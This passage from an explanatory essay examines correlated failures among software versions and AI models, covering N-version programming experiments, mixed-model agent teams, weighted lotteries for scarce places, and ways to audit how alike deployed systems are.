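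In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had isolated their programmers in the same way, and that some of them worked 3,000 miles apart. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The critics had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA group that included one of the critics ran that test on 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

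Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's data, where a majority vote of three programs failed about 1/19 as often as a single program. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed less than 1/600 as often.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They combined 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the same program, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

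Using a different company's agent often did not prevent identical failures. Among pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both had faults, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same tests. Among such pairs from the same system, 34 of 52 (65%) did. Many programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can contain a long, flat triangle. Some other failures came from an ambiguity in the instructions, which were the same for every agent.

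Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst trios failed 419 times, because two of their three members had the same fault. Mixing models therefore protects well against a mistake that only one of them makes, but poorly against a mistake that most of them make.

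Varying prompts or training seeds may not restore independence any better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged other models' answers were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. The researchers had predicted that judges from the same model family or with the same prompt style would have more strongly correlated errors, but neither explained the errors the judges shared.

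### Teams of different models

Agents that work together may gain from different skills even if their errors are correlated, but they also have to coordinate. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 configurations, all with the same computing budget. Adding agents was unlikely to help once a single agent's success rate passed about 45 percent.

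*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a preprint mainly about coordination, reports a small test of 13 mixed-model teams on web research. When one agent directed the others, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. When the agents debated as equals and voted, mixed teams scored 2 points higher, largely because of the stronger member. These comparisons can't separate the effect of variety from that of ability, because replacing a strong model with a weaker one changes both. Directed mixed teams didn't always score lower. In a separate test, a team with a weaker Claude model directing stronger ones scored 0.42, compared with 0.32 for a team using only the stronger model.

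*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, comparing each mixed team of three models with the average score of those models when each worked with two copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 points. But most did better on the basic tasks, and five had almost the same total score as the baseline. This fits the results from coordination games, where copies match each other more easily than different models do.

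Including a strong model does not guarantee a strong team either. When pairs of agents solved mazes together in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did worse with a weaker partner than with a copy of itself, even though it could veto bad moves. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second, partly because o3 then imitated its partner's way of describing the maze. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) similarly found that teams of different leading models failed to make use of their most expert members.

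Other designs have worked better. In *AgentFugue* (2026), four models from different developers worked on the same questions and shared notes through a common memory. Every model did better than it had alone, and the weakest gained most. Adding models also added agents, however, which may explain some of the gain. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) controls for this by running the same procedure with only the group's best model, and reports that the mixture was more accurate.

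Mixing models seems to help most when agents can pool or compare work they have done separately, and least when they must keep adjusting to one another as they go.

### Lotteries for scarce places

Another way to make decisions less alike is to leave part of them to chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that fairness sometimes requires this. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a reason someone is owed a good as a matter of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, each should have an equal chance of getting it. If one claim is only slightly stronger, it would be odd for the other patient's chance to drop to zero. Broome therefore proposes a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better chances.

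Their second argument is that predictions are uncertain. An algorithm that always picks the highest scores treats tiny differences in score as meaningful. When many organizations use similar algorithms, the same people lose out every time.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a lottery can itself be very unfair. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99 percent chance of surviving with it and the other with a 1 percent chance. It would be wrong for the second patient to win. They respond with a partial lottery. For example, if 200 people apply for 50 interviews, the 25 strongest get interviews automatically, and the next 50 enter a weighted lottery for the remaining 25 interviews.

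Suppose three employers have the same ranking and each holds this lottery separately. If the 50 people in the lottery have about equal chances, each is rejected by all three with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. About 131 people then get no interview anywhere, compared with 150 if every employer interviews the top 50. In Jain and colleagues' simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected utility (here, the share of chosen people who turn out to be good choices) by 2 percent cut the rate at which people were rejected everywhere by more than 20 percent.

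This works only if each employer's draw is separate. If a vendor draws one number per applicant and sends it to every employer, an applicant who loses at one employer loses at all of them, much as the copies in Ezaki and colleagues' study all acted alike when they had the same identifier. A lottery for jobs instead of interviews would change who is left out but not how many, since the number of jobs is fixed.

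A lottery can also be limited to the cases where the algorithm is least certain. Using Swiss data on unemployed people, Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different samples. People whom every version ranked near the top got help automatically, and the others' chances depended on how many versions had ranked them there. With one type of model, this assigned 32 percent of the places by lottery and lowered the share of well-chosen recipients from 64.3 to 64.1 percent. A lottery of the same size among people near the cutoff lowered it to 63.7 percent.

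Some people will still object to any loss of accuracy, but Jain and colleagues reply that a small loss may fall within the predictions' uncertainty and so may not be real. They also accept that lotteries have no place in criminal justice, where each defendant should be judged on the facts rather than compared with others.

Random selection makes accountability harder to secure. An applicant rejected by a random draw has no reason to challenge, and a biased employer could blame chance. To guard against this, employers could record each person's odds before the draw and let someone else generate the random numbers. Without such records, an auditor would need about 200 applications to reliably detect that a group had a 40 percent chance of selection instead of the promised 50 percent.

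### What each kind of difference can change

Variety can come from several sources, and each affects a different part of what copies have in common.

| What differs between agents | What this can change | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Flaws peculiar to one model or developer | Errors common to most models, and false shared inputs |
| Information | Errors caused by reading the same incomplete file | A bias in how the model interprets any file |
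| Role or prompt | Which action or method each copy chooses | Knowledge that the weights lack |
| Random draws | Crowding on one option, and repeated rejection of the same people | A wrong average answer |
| Timing | Simultaneous action, and what later agents can observe | What each agent would do in the same situation |

The earlier experiments partly support this. Personas and higher temperatures made copies differ more often, though still less often than people did, and private random numbers helped some models but not others. In Kohli's simulations, staggering trades and varying selling thresholds reduced losses, while switching providers had not. Trading halts act on the whole market and do not require the agents to differ.

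Randomness can lower the measured correlation without making a group more accurate. In the example of agents that forecast the price of boxes, each forecast had an error of $10 and the correlation between errors was 0.5. If every agent adds independent noise of $10 to its forecast, the correlation falls to 0.25. But the average of many forecasts still has an error of about $7, because the noise cancels out and the shared error remains. Each agent's own forecast gets worse, with its error rising to about $14. Noise is still useful for spreading agents across suppliers or roads.

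A different method of checking may add more independence than a different language model. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends human review and rule-based checks alongside AI judges with different training. A rule that stops any payment more than 5 percent above last month's price will miss many false invoices, but its result doesn't depend on how an invoice is worded.

### The case for one well-tested model

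Variety costs money that a firm could spend on testing. In the invoice example, a single checker does better than a pair with a correlation of 0.6 if testing cuts its error rate from 5 percent to below 3.1 percent. It would need an error rate below 0.25 percent to do better than an independent pair. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports an argument for putting the whole budget into one reliable version. Ron and colleagues' data give this some support, since 27 of their 48 programs never failed, and any of these would have done better than the average trio. But those 27 would be hard to identify in advance, because all 48 had passed the original 200 tests.

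Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several versions are more reliable than one good one and worth their cost when failure is expensive. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, show that the benefit varies too much to be assumed. Voting among versions cut failures 19-fold in Knight and Leveson's data and 2- to 64-fold in NASA's, depending on the conditions. As programs became more reliable, the benefit tended to grow in Knight and Leveson's data and shrink in NASA's.

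The choice that is safer for each firm may be worse for the group. Suppose a thousand firms can either share one model, which has a 2 percent chance per year of a fault that stops every copy, or split evenly among ten models, each with an independent 4 percent chance. The shared model stops an average of 20 firms per year and the ten models stop 40, so each firm is safer with the shared one. But a fault in the shared model stops all thousand firms at once, while a fault in one of the ten stops a hundred.

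If harm is proportional to the number of firms that stop, the shared model is better. But if harm grows with the square of that number, because firms can no longer cover for one another, the expected harm is 20,000 units with the shared model and about 5,400 with ten models. The argument for one model is therefore strongest for routine errors that each firm can absorb on its own, and weakest for services that have no substitute when every firm stops.

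### Measuring correlation across deployments

Several groups want someone to measure how alike deployed systems are. An auditor would need to know which model each system runs, how the systems perform on the same cases, and what happens when they fail. No single organization has all this information. Model developers know which customers call their models, software vendors know which model is inside a product, and the firms that use the product know what it decided.

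Trout and colleagues want insurers to share an incident database and to track how much of their business depends on each leading model, partly with usage data from the developers. They also propose that governments require disclosure of severe incidents and that the US standards agency, NIST, run a voluntary, anonymized database like the one NASA runs for aviation. Insurers have a reason to collect the data because one fault could produce claims from many customers at once. But firms may be reluctant to report failures that could raise their premiums or lead to lawsuits.

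In hiring, an audit would also have to track individual applicants. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that US agencies monitor monoculture, but employers now report aggregated and anonymized data, so nobody can tell from them whether the same person was rejected everywhere. The researchers could link applications in their study because all the applications went through one vendor. Linking records from several vendors would require a common identifier for each applicant, and therefore strong privacy protection.

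Testing models directly is simpler, because an auditor can give them all the same questions and count how often they fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement on unusual cases as a possible warning sign. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* shows that correlation depends on the baseline and on which models the audit includes, so an auditor who reports a correlation should also publish the count of joint failures.

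Rare failures are much harder to measure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish that software versions fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. If two checkers each miss one false invoice in 10,000, independence implies that both miss one in 100 million. Even if joint misses are 100 times as common, an auditor who tests both checkers on 100,000 false invoices will probably see none. Incident records pooled from many firms could cover far more cases, if someone eventually notices the invoices that both checkers missed.
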